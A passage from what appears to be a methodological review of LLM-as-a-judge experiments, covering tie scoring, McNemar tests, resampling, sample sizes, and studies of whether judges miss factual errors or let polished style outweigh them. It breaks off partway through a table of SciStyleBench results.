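| Half a win for each answer | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| A failure to choose the model answer | 55% | 30% | −25 points |
| Missing | 69% | 75% | +6 points |

Counting ties as half a win is usually best for a preference rate, because it treats the two answers alike. Counting them as failures measures how often the model answer wins outright. Dropping them leaves only the pairs where the judge picked a winner, and corruption can change which pairs those are. Researchers can avoid most of the ambiguity by publishing the number of wins, losses and ties for every condition.

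Scoring may also explain why combining both answer orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% in *Judging the Judges*, on a test where one answer is clearly better. The study counted every disagreement between orders as a tie and marked ties wrong. Half credit for each disagreement would have given roughly the average accuracy of the two orders, which is not necessarily below 73.4%.

Replies without a readable verdict need their own category, separate from ties. Phi-4-mini gave a usable verdict on only 1.9% of Mikhailov and colleagues' Yoruba comparisons.

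### A worked analysis of 200 questions

Suppose an experimenter has 200 questions, each with a human answer and a model answer. The judge compares the human answer with three versions of the model answer: the original, one with a factual error and one with a control edit. Running each comparison in both answer orders takes 1,200 judge calls. For simplicity, assume the judge never declares a tie and picks the same answer in both orders.

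The model answer wins 140 of the 200 clean comparisons, or 70%. The edits then change some of the verdicts:

| Edit to the model answer | Model to human | Human to model | Unchanged | New preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 30 | 10 | 160 | 60% |
| Control edit | 12 | 10 | 178 | 69% |

McNemar's test asks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would allow. It ignores the questions on which the verdict stayed the same. If $n_1$ verdicts move from model to human and $n_2$ move back, the statistic is

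$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_1 - n_2)^2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

For the factual error, this is 20² / 40 = 10.0, with a p-value of about 0.002. For the control edit, it is 2² / 22 = 0.18, with a p-value of about 0.67. One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ, so the experimenter has to compare them directly before concluding that the error mattered more than the rewording.

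The net shift towards the human answer is 10 points for the error and 1 point for the control edit, a difference of 9 points. The variance of each net shift is

$$\frac{(n_1 + n_2) - (n_1 - n_2)^2/N}{N^2}$$

where N is the number of questions. This gives standard errors of 3.1 and 2.3 points. If the two shifts were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 3.9 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 17 points.

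The shifts aren't independent, because both start from the same clean verdicts. If the judge chose the human answer in one clean comparison by a fluke, both edited versions might appear to win that question back for the model. The clean verdicts then cancel out when the experimenter subtracts one shift from the other:

$$(\text{clean} - \text{error}) - (\text{clean} - \text{control}) = \text{control} - \text{error}$$

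The 9 points are the gap between preference rates of 69% and 60%. Their uncertainty depends on how many questions get different verdicts in those two conditions, which the table doesn't show. If the two edits never changed the verdict on the same question, 62 questions would differ and the interval would again be about 1 to 17 points. If the questions they changed overlapped as much as possible, only 18 would differ and the interval would narrow to about 5 to 13 points. Assuming independence is therefore cautious here, but it ignores information the experimenter already has.

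Resampling by question uses that information. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the verdicts on each question together. It recalculates the 9-point difference, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. This also works when questions are scored 0, 0.5 or 1 to allow for ties or disagreements between orders.

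Resampling individual verdicts would treat the two orders of a pair as independent questions, which could make the confidence interval too narrow. The problem was larger for Mikhailov and colleagues because five models answered each instruction. This produced up to ten pairs per instruction, so they resampled whole instructions.

### Repeated calls and several errors per question

Asking the judge about the same pair several times makes its verdict on that pair more reliable, but it doesn't add questions. If $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in the effect between questions, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance from the judge's randomness and k is the number of calls per condition, the variance of the average effect over N questions is

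$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_j^2/k}{N}$$

When the two sources of variance are equal, making three calls per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third. Doubling the number of questions halves it, which is the most that even unlimited calls on the original questions could achieve. Repeated calls are still useful for a judge that often contradicts itself, particularly when human answers are expensive to collect.

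Testing several errors on one question has a similar limit. An experimenter could make five versions of a model answer, each with a different false claim, and get 1,000 corrupted comparisons from 200 questions. If the effects within a question have a correlation of 0.3, those comparisons carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. The extra errors help show that a result doesn't depend on one kind of mistake. All five versions should stay together during resampling. Each question should also have the same total weight, or long answers with many claims will dominate the average.

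### How many questions a small effect needs

The required sample depends on the net shift and on how many verdicts change in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, an approximate formula is

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where d is the share of questions whose verdict changes and δ is the net shift, both as proportions.

| Net shift | 10% of verdicts change | 20% change | 30% change |
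|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 questions | 160 | 240 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |

*Judging the Judges* estimates that 400 questions are enough to detect a difference of 4 to 5 points, assuming 40 to 50 verdicts switch between right and wrong. But 92 verdicts switched when it compared two judging methods for Claude Sonnet 4. With that many switches, the smallest difference that 400 questions could reliably detect would be nearly 7 points.

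For comparing a corruption with its control edit, d should be the share of questions on which the two versions get different verdicts. In the worked example, d is between 9% and 31%, so reliably detecting the 9-point difference could take about 90 to 300 questions. A pilot can narrow that range by estimating d.

The forty questions in Salinas and colleagues' study of law professors would be too few for most purposes. With one pair per question and 20% of verdicts changing, an experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 20 points or more, which would require almost every change to go the same way. Each question had about four human answers and two model answers, so more pairs are available, but pairs that share a question or an answer are not independent.

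## Missing an error versus giving it little weight

Suppose a judge still chooses the model's answer about irrevocable offers after an experimenter has changed its three-month limit to six. The judge may have missed the error. It may have detected the error but given more weight to the answer's other qualities. Or its prompt may have asked for the better answer without saying that accuracy comes first, in which case it could reasonably choose a clear, complete answer with one wrong number. Style could have outweighed the error only if the judge detected it.

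The preference rate can't separate these explanations. In the simple formula, a judge with b = 0.4 chooses the model answer 61% of the time after one error, down from 70%. A judge that detects only a quarter of the errors, but gives each of those a weight of 1.5, also chooses it 61% of the time (0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 70%). A source or a search tool might help the judge that misses errors, while the one that gives them little weight needs different instructions or training.

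*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) similarly distinguishes judgment errors, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, from judgment biases, where it systematically favours irrelevant attributes. It argues that earlier work often mislabelled missed factual mistakes as biases. The two kinds of failure can overlap, though, because polished writing might also make a factual mistake harder to notice.

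### Four questions about the same error

An experimenter can find out where a judge goes wrong by asking it four questions about each corrupted answer. Each question needs a separate conversation so that an earlier question doesn't alert the judge to the error.

1. Is this statement true? The judge sees only the false claim, reworded to stand alone: "Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant's signed promise can keep an offer open without payment for up to six months."
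2. Does this answer contain any factual errors? The judge reads the whole corrupted answer and lists what is wrong.
3. Which answer is more accurate? The judge compares the corrupted answer with the other, uncorrupted one.
4. Which answer is better overall? This uses the prompt from the main experiment.

The judge should also answer the same questions about the clean versions. Otherwise, a judge that calls every statement false would appear to know contract law well.

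Asking the judge about the statement alone tests whether it knows the fact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. Telling such a judge to give accuracy more weight wouldn't help it catch the error.

When the judge lists errors in the full answer, the experimenter has to check that the list includes the inserted one. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, used a language model to check whether each passage the system under test picked out matched an inserted error. One match was enough for success, which favours a system that picks out many passages.

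*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows that a loose matching rule can overstate how many errors a judge finds. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in answers without seeing the source documents. It appeared to find 95% of the errors when any overlap between its quotations and a human-marked error counted as a match, but only 65% when its complaint also had to identify the error. The first figure was higher because the judge quoted much of each answer. Counting its complaints about error-free answers would reveal this over-quoting.

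The next table shows what the most informative patterns suggest when one answer is corrupted and the other is not.

| Calls the false statement false | Names the error in the full answer | Picks the uncorrupted answer as more accurate | Picks the uncorrupted answer overall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | The judge doesn't know the fact |
| Yes | No | No | No | It knows the fact but overlooked the error |
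| Yes | Yes | No | No | It thinks the other answer is even less accurate, or its verdict contradicts its own finding |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | It valued other qualities more, or its prompt didn't make accuracy decisive |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | The other answer exposed the error, or the judge chose correctly for another reason |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It noticed the error and may have penalised it |

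Judges sometimes give verdicts that contradict their own reasoning. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember information about users, includes a manual review of its judges' mistakes. For POLLUX, one of the two judges, it reports a relatively large share of cases in which the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict didn't follow from it. Judges also often recognised that an answer was imperfect without seeing that its central meaning was wrong, so a judge can mention an error and still fail to understand how serious it is.

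When a judge identifies the more accurate answer but prefers the other, the experimenter can find out why by asking for the better answer again and adding an instruction that factual errors outweigh everything else. If the judge switches, the original prompt hadn't made clear that accuracy came first. If it doesn't, other qualities outweighed a known error despite the instruction. Those qualities aren't necessarily stylistic, since the model answer may cover more of the law.

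Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs and chooses the corrupted model answer in 122 of them. The follow-up questions might divide those 122 pairs like this:

| What the judge did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Called the false statement true | 45 |
| Knew it was false but didn't name it in the full answer | 37 |
| Named it but still rated the model answer more accurate | 12 |
| Rated the human answer more accurate, and switched when told that accuracy decides | 18 |
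| Rated the human answer more accurate, and didn't switch | 10 |

The judge missed the error in 82 of the 122 pairs, and only 10 pairs show it preferring an answer it had identified as less accurate despite being told not to. The 61% preference rate therefore doesn't show by itself that the judge gives factual accuracy little weight. These counts are estimates, because a judge that guesses will pick the more accurate answer half the time. Repeating the questions would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

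The same questions can show whether style affects detection. If the experimenter puts the six-month error in both answers and the judge names it more often in the professor's, then something about the model's answer makes the error harder to detect. That could be its polish or the number of other claims around the error.

### How much the prompt and a search tool can change

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested both instructions and web search on long factual answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers added factual errors to one of them by hand. GPT-4o then judged the pairs:

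| Prompt for GPT-4o | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Longer instructions, including writing its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

The figures measure how often the judge preferred the answer without the added errors. Changing the prompt alone raised this rate by 15 points, so the 63% can't measure only what GPT-4o knew. But writing its own answer first may have helped GPT-4o both notice errors and take them more seriously, so we can't tell from the gain whether it had been missing errors or giving them little weight.

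The search tool broke each answer into separate claims, looked them up, and gave the results to the judge before its final decision. That decision used a new prompt, so search may not account for all of the rise from 63% to 81%. The system used the original prompts only when it decided that search wouldn't help, which explains why the two results with search are so close.

GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger judges may need less help. The study's human annotators also had trouble with these answers, choosing the right one 76.83% of the time on average when they didn't declare a tie.

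### The KUDGE false-information test

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on missed errors. Their benchmark, KUDGE, tests automated judges in Korean and English. For the false-information test, they started with 106 model-written answers that people had scored above four out of five, and excluded 18 with unsuitable tasks, such as inventing a story. One annotator added false information to the remaining 88 by changing a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. Three reviewers then checked whether the changed passages were true. The researchers kept the 54 answers whose false information all three recognised and discarded the other 34.

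Two LLM judges and two reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models, compared each corrupted answer with its original. The LLM judges also assessed each corrupted answer without seeing the original. The researchers read the judges' written feedback in both settings to see whether it named the actual error.

| Judge | Chose the original | Approximate 95% interval | Named the error, one answer | Named the error, both answers |
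|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 55–79% | 9 of 54 | 32 of 54 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 53–78% | 9 of 54 | 26 of 54 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B (reward model) | 42.6% | 30–56% | No feedback | No feedback |
| FsfairX-RM-8B (reward model) | 38.9% | 27–52% | No feedback | No feedback |

With only 54 pairs, the intervals are wide. Both reward models' intervals include 50%, so their accuracy may be no different from chance, although Son and colleagues emphasise that they scored below it. The LLM judges did better than chance, but how much better is unclear.

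The feedback suggests that most failures on single answers happened because the judge missed the error. Each LLM judge named the error in only 9 of the 54 answers. GPT-4o caught one of the 34 changed words and four of the seven changed paragraphs, while Claude caught none of the words and six of the paragraphs. The judges found errors much more easily when they saw the original beside the corrupted copy, as one would expect when almost everything else is identical.

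Claude named the error in 32 pairs and chose the original answer in 37. If it chose correctly whenever it named the error, it was right in only 5 of the other 22 pairs, when guessing would give about 11. It may have named some errors and still chosen the corrupted answer. It may also have chosen wrongly because of differences it made up, since one judge made up differences between the answers in 13 pairs and the other in 16. The published counts don't show which happened, but a table of verdicts by whether the feedback named the error would.

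Discarding errors that reviewers missed also makes the test easier. Some of the 34 discarded edits may have left the answer true, and those were rightly discarded. Others may have been real errors that were too subtle for the reviewers, and a judge would probably have missed many of those too. If GPT-4o had missed all 34, it would have named 10% of the errors instead of 17%. Checking the changed claims against a source would remove the edits that left the answer true and keep the subtle errors.

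These results are for judges from 2024, on questions mostly about Korean culture. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' more recent test of almost identical copies, although those questions covered other subjects.

### Supplying a source or a reference answer

Giving the judge a source makes the error easier to detect, which can help show why a corrupted answer wins. If the judge stops preferring the corrupted answer once it can read section 2-205 of the Code, it had probably missed the error before. If it still prefers that answer, it probably gives the error little weight, or the prompt doesn't make accuracy decisive. But a source may also lead the judge to treat accuracy as more important, so it helps to check again whether the judge can name the error.

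Kumar and colleagues measured how much a source document helps judges by running the same judges with and without it. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.8, and they assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so chance is 0.5. It ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

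In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its retrieved passages didn't say. The reply sounded careful, and the judge found no error in three attempts without the passages. When the judge could read them, it found that one gave a price per square foot.

That error, like the labels on the 1,100 claims, concerns faithfulness, which is whether a document supports a claim. No judge can reliably assess that without reading the document, whatever its background knowledge. The low scores therefore don't show that Opus 4.8 would miss a false statement about contract law.

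Unlike a source, a reference answer gives one acceptable answer and may leave out the evidence for others. It can help when a question has only one right answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a model that had answered a question wrongly could still judge other answers accurately when given a reference. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, balanced accuracy on such questions rose from 0.645 to 0.852 with the source and to 0.919 with a reference answer instead.

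On news summaries, giving the judge a correct human-written summary as a reference along with the article, rather than the article alone, lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The share of correct sentences it flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as mistakes.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found the same kind of mistake in judging answers to questions. Of 624 answers judged against references, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 wrongly rejected, mostly because the references were incomplete. This could distort a comparison between a person's answer and a model's. If a professor's short answer were the reference, the judge might penalise a longer model answer for including correct law that the professor had left out.

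Relevant passages from a source are usually safer than a reference answer, and they can be short. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but made slightly more false complaints.

A judge's knowledge and how the prompt presents a reference may both matter. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) test both in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first measure what judges know about a task, then add a reference at different positions in the prompt.

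### When the reference is wrong

Supplying a source or reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. They took questions from four datasets and wrote two answers to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. Thirteen judges then graded both answers against each reference. A judge that followed the reference would accept the matching answer and reject the other, even when the reference was false.

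GPT-4o's accuracy at judging answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones drawn at random from other questions. It still rejected most answers that disagreed with the false reference, but it accepted only 14% of those that agreed, apparently because it detected that they were wrong.

The drop almost disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the procedure when it didn't conflict with their answers. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

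Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2. In one case, the false reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and that the enemy was Shere Khan, so it rejected the answer that matched the reference.

Lee and colleagues write that all of the judges showed substantial drops, but GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The failure is therefore common in older judges but may not affect the best current ones much.

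Whether GPT-4o failed at all depends on its task. A judge asked about faithfulness should accept Bing Russell, but a judge asked about accuracy should reject him. An experimenter therefore needs to decide which of the two to test before choosing the corruption. For the merchant's three-month limit, the possibilities are:

| Limit in the source | Limit in the answer | Accuracy judge | Faithfulness judge |
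|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Three months | Accept | Accept |
| Three months | Six months | Reject | Reject |
| Six months | Three months | Accept | Reject |
| Six months | Six months | Reject | Accept |

Corrupting only the answer gives the first two rows. Both kinds of judge should give the same verdicts there, so the experimenter can't tell whether the judge read the source or remembered the law. Corrupting the source as well separates the two kinds of judge. The experimenter has to make the answer false in the real world to test accuracy, and make it disagree with the source to test faithfulness. For faithfulness, it's best to include cases where the source is false.

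The same prompt may not suit both tasks. *Task Matters* found that asking models to explain their answers made them rely more on the supplied text. This helped on tasks that needed only the text but hurt on those that needed the model's own knowledge.

### Factual, fictional and counterfactual inputs

A judge's memory can also distort small differences in faithfulness scores. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models describe false information less faithfully than true information. They stored facts about Czech and Slovak subjects as short records, such as a battle and its date. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in real names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by using invented ones. Nine models turned the records into sentences, and an LLM judge scored each result for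 faithfulness from 1 to 5.

One record gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Llama 4 Scout changed it to 1620, the true date, although it was told to copy values exactly. A judge should reward that correction when scoring accuracy but penalise it when scoring faithfulness.

Such corrections seem to have been rare. With Kimi K3 as the judge, counterfactual records scored only 0.049 points lower on average than factual ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same sentences, the difference was 0.177, more than three times as large. To decide which judge to trust, the researchers compared scores from five judge settings with human scores. The table shows the agreement for four of these settings, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa.

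| Judge | 540 sentences used to tune the prompt | 108 new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Opus 5 agreed most closely with people, but it was too expensive to score the full set of more than 100,000 sentences, so the researchers used Kimi. DeepSeek did much worse on the new sentences even though the researchers had used it to tune the prompt.

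Even Kimi's small penalty may come from the judge. On the human-scored sentences, Kimi's scores were higher than people's by 0.35 points for factual records but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point difference is large enough to make the 0.049-point penalty doubtful, although it can't simply be subtracted because the researchers chose a sample with more bad sentences than usual.

Telling the judge which records were false did not solve the problem. DeepSeek's scores rose by an average of 0.148, and its agreement with people fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's scores changed no more than expected from running it twice.

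Fictional inputs avoid some of this conflict because the judge has no memory of them. To test faithfulness, an experimenter could invent a country whose commercial code keeps a merchant's offer open for six months, then change the limit in the answer to three months. The judge might still think of the American rule, but no real law could make the invented code wrong. This corruption couldn't be used to test factual accuracy, which requires a real law.

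## How heavily judges weigh errors against style

A judge can notice an error and still choose the answer that contains it, because it likes the way that answer is written. To find out how much weight the judge gives to each, an experimenter needs answers that differ only in style and accuracy. A professor's answer and a model's won't do, because they also differ in what they cover. A crossed design solves this by starting from one answer and writing it in four versions:

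| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | If a merchant signs something saying an offer for goods stays open, they're stuck with it for up to three months, even if nobody paid them. | If a merchant signs something saying an offer for goods stays open, they're stuck with it for up to six months, even if nobody paid them. |
| Polished | A merchant's signed written promise to keep an offer for goods open is binding without payment, for up to three months. | A merchant's signed written promise to keep an offer for goods open is binding without payment, for up to six months. |

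The judge then compares the versions in pairs. If style and errors simply add up, as in the earlier formula for human and model answers, then

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{first answer preferred}) = s\,(p_1 - p_2) + b\,(e_2 - e_1)$$

Here $p$ is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one, $e$ is the number of inserted errors, and $s$ is the weight of polish. If the rewriting changes only style, then $s$ reflects only style, unlike the clean advantage $a$, and $s/b$ is the number of errors that would cancel the benefit of polish.

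Suppose two judges like polish equally but give errors different weights:

| Pair (first answer against second) | Log-odds for the first | s = 0.85, b = 1.5 | s = 0.85, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished correct against plain correct | s | 70% | 70% |
| Plain correct against plain false | b | 82% | 60% |
| Polished correct against plain false | s + b | 91% | 78% |
| Polished false against plain correct | s − b | 34% | 61% |

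Comparing a polished false answer with a plain correct one shows whether a judge weighs errors more heavily than style, because this is the only pair in which the more polished answer is less accurate. Both judges in the table reward polish and penalise errors, but only the one with the lower b usually chooses the polished false answer.

Measuring s and b separately and calculating the result of the decisive pair works only if the formula is right, and it could easily be wrong. For example, a judge might check the facts first and use style only to break ties. It would choose the polished version in every pair of equally accurate answers, which looks like an overwhelming bias, but it would never choose a polished falsehood over a plain truth. Many tests of style bias use only pairs with the same content, so they can't distinguish this fairly harmless judge from one that lets style override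 facts.

The other pairs can still show whether polish hides errors. If a judge prefers the correct version 82% of the time when both versions are plain but only 65% when both are polished, the same error affects the judge's choice less in polished prose, perhaps because the judge misses it more often.

### False, short and ungrammatical answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) reports an early experiment that crossed accuracy with length. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in twelve ways. Eight versions combined four levels of accuracy (correct, one minor error, about three minor errors, about three major errors) with two lengths, roughly 100 and 50 words. The other four, also in two lengths, were meant to be factually correct but imitated English learners who make spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers read all the answers and corrected those in which GPT-4 had not followed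 instructions.

Comparing every version with every other in both orders took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and a pool of 377 crowd workers judged all of them, and 20 experts, each with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The expected share of wins for A over B is

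$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. This is the logistic formula again in different units, with about 174 points to one logit. The table shows how many points each change cost, relative to a correct answer of about 100 words:

| Change | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 67 | 55 | 25 | 17 |
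| About three minor factual errors | 276 | 138 | 138 | 59 |
| About three major factual errors | 621 | 341 | 270 | 66 |
| Half the length | 386 | 268 | 133 | 121 |
| Spelling mistakes | 269 | 194 | 24 | 50 |
| Grammar mistakes | 711 | 416 | 54 | 76 |

One minor error lowered an answer's rating from GPT-4 by 67 points, or 0.39 logits, which is almost exactly the lenient judge's b in the worked examples. Halving an answer's length lowered its rating more than three minor errors did. Based on the ratings, GPT-4 would be expected to prefer the long answer with three minor errors to the short correct one about 65% of the time, and a fluent answer with three major errors to a correct one in broken English about 63% of the time. The experts would prefer the fluent answer with major errors only 22% of the time.

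The paper's abstract overstates these results when it reports that answers with factual errors were rated above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. GPT-4 and Claude-1 both rated the short correct answer well above the long one with three major errors. The experts preferred correct but ungrammatical answers to those with several factual errors, whether minor or major, though their ratings are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

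In some of its explanations, GPT-4 pointed out the errors in an answer with several major ones and still preferred it to the short correct answer. But the prompt had asked it to consider the level of detail, and a 50-word answer usually has less, so some of the penalty for brevity came from following the prompt.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote a new answer for each version instead of editing one. For a question about dealing with stress, its correct answer recommended exercise, diet, sleep, relaxation and a support network. The version with spelling mistakes left out sleep and the support network but added deep breathing and hobbies. A judge that preferred the correct version could have been reacting to the difference in advice as much as to the spelling mistakes.

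The errors also vary in quality. The "minor errors" version of the stress answer suggests playing tennis, sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen, but the tennis suggestion isn't clearly false. The "major errors" version recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing, which changes the tone as much as the facts. Judges would look too lenient if the minor errors were weak and too strict if the major ones were absurd.

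#### What separate ratings changed

Wu and Aji then asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent queries. Each column below comes from its own set of verdicts, so only the order within a column matters:

| Version | Overall | Accuracy | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1200 | 1415 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1199 |
| Three minor errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1200 |
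| Three major errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 | 995 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 771 | 1018 | 560 |

When GPT-4 judged accuracy separately, the short correct answer moved above the long one with three minor errors, and the ungrammatical answer moved above the one with three major errors. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many of the errors that other qualities had outweighed in its overall verdicts. Asking about accuracy separately takes little extra effort, and this is good evidence that it helps. It made little difference with the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963).

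The separate ratings were still not independent. Bad grammar lowered an answer's accuracy rating by 182 points, although the answer had no deliberate factual errors. Three major errors lowered the language rating by 420 points, although the prose should have been as fluent as before. Some of this could reflect real differences between the newly written answers, but it looks a lot like an overall impression affecting every rating. An accuracy score from an LLM judge can therefore still partly reflect style.

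### Wrong facts, sarcasm and false references

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, edited existing answers instead. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They started with the answers of the best-scoring model in their tests, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Each time, they altered all of the original answers in one way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

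| Change to every answer | Who made it | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | GPT-4o-mini | 8% |
| One salient fact changed | The researchers | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | GPT-4o-mini | 96% |

If the model had originally won half its comparisons, the false fact would lower its win rate to 43.5% and the sarcasm would lower it to 2%. On the logit scale, sarcasm would lower the win rate about fifteen times as much as a false fact. The factual edits were not trivial. One kind changed a condition that always holds to one that never does.

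But the two edits differ greatly in size. The researchers changed one fact by hand and left the rest of the answer alone, while GPT-4o-mini made every sentence irritating. It would be fairer to make only one sentence sarcastic, or to vary the number of false facts and sarcastic sentences together. GPT-4o-mini may also have changed other things while rewriting.

The bland version partly answers that last objection, because GPT-4o-mini also rewrote those answers in full and they lost only 8%. Rewriting alone therefore can't explain a loss of 96%, though it could explain more of the 63% loss for compression. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini not to remove any factual claims, but it is hard to compress an answer "as much as possible" without losing something useful.

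The judge also compared each altered answer only with GPT-4's, never a sarcastic correct answer with a polite false one, so the result for that pair has to be inferred. The inference is probably safe because the gap is so large. Preferring politeness may be reasonable, though, since most people would not want a rude assistant and the benchmark is meant to identify the better answer overall. The loss of only 13% may also reflect false facts that GPT-4o-mini missed.

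Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness and three other qualities alongside an overall preference. Across the models they tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness. They conclude that judges implicitly give style more weight than the instructions do. But the correlations would look the same if the judge formed an overall impression and then reported it as the style score. Wu and Aji's results suggest that this can happen.

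A later experiment found judges much harsher on errors. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and others, had supplied 142 questions, each with one clean answer and four altered ones written by GPT. For *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues took 50 of these questions with their clean answers. They had GPT-4o add one feature at a time to the answers, such as a factual error, a misleading reference or extra words. Judges then scored each answer alone, from 1 to 10.

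GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 for clean answers to 4.00 for those with factual errors. GPT-5.1's fell from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22. Padding the answers lowered GPT-4o's average only to 8.78. Gao and colleagues describe a false or irrelevant reference as a test of whether judges defer to authority, and it lowered GPT-4o's score to 3.94, slightly more than a factual error did. An invented reference is itself a false claim, so a judge that penalises it is probably checking accuracy and not just ignoring style.

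These low scores are hard to reconcile with how the altered answers were selected, though. The researchers kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o scored it 9 or higher, and sent the rest back for improvement. GPT-4o then gave the answers they kept an average of 4.00. The researchers used both a short prompt and a stricter, detailed one, but in their other tests the choice of prompt changed GPT-4o's average scores by at most one point. Without an explanation for the other four points, the size of these penalties is hard to trust. Because the judges scored answers one at a time, the experiment also doesn't show which they would choose if they compared a plain correct answer with a polished false one.

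### SciStyleBench

The largest attempt to vary style and substance separately is SciStyleBench, which *Style Wins, Substance Loses* introduced in August 2026. Its researchers took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write each in 15 variants:

| Group | Variants |
|---|---|
| References | The original text; a paraphrase; a plain version without rhetoric |
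| Changes of style | Verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; emphasis on novelty; emphasis on applications |
| Changes of substance | Hollow (support removed); flawed (logical weaknesses added); enriched (substance added) |
| Mixtures | Hollow with grand and novel framing; flawed with overconfidence; enriched and verbose; grand, novel and practical framing together |

Judges scored every variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so in three settings: without any literature, with a fixed set of abstracts from the field, and with the 50 abstracts most relevant to the idea. Each setting had 9,000 texts, for a total of 27,000.

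The study uses three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average change in score when only the style changes, so lower is better. The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance scores higher: enriched over plain, plain over hollow, and plain over flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the same share for the decisive pairs, in which the better idea is plain and the worse one is persuasively packaged.

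To reduce the bias, the researchers trained a small model, SciStyleExtractor, that reads each idea before the judge does. It gives the judge a note naming the style, estimating how far it departs from neutral, and telling the judge not to reward it. The table averages the published results of each general-purpose judge over the three settings, without and with these notes:

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
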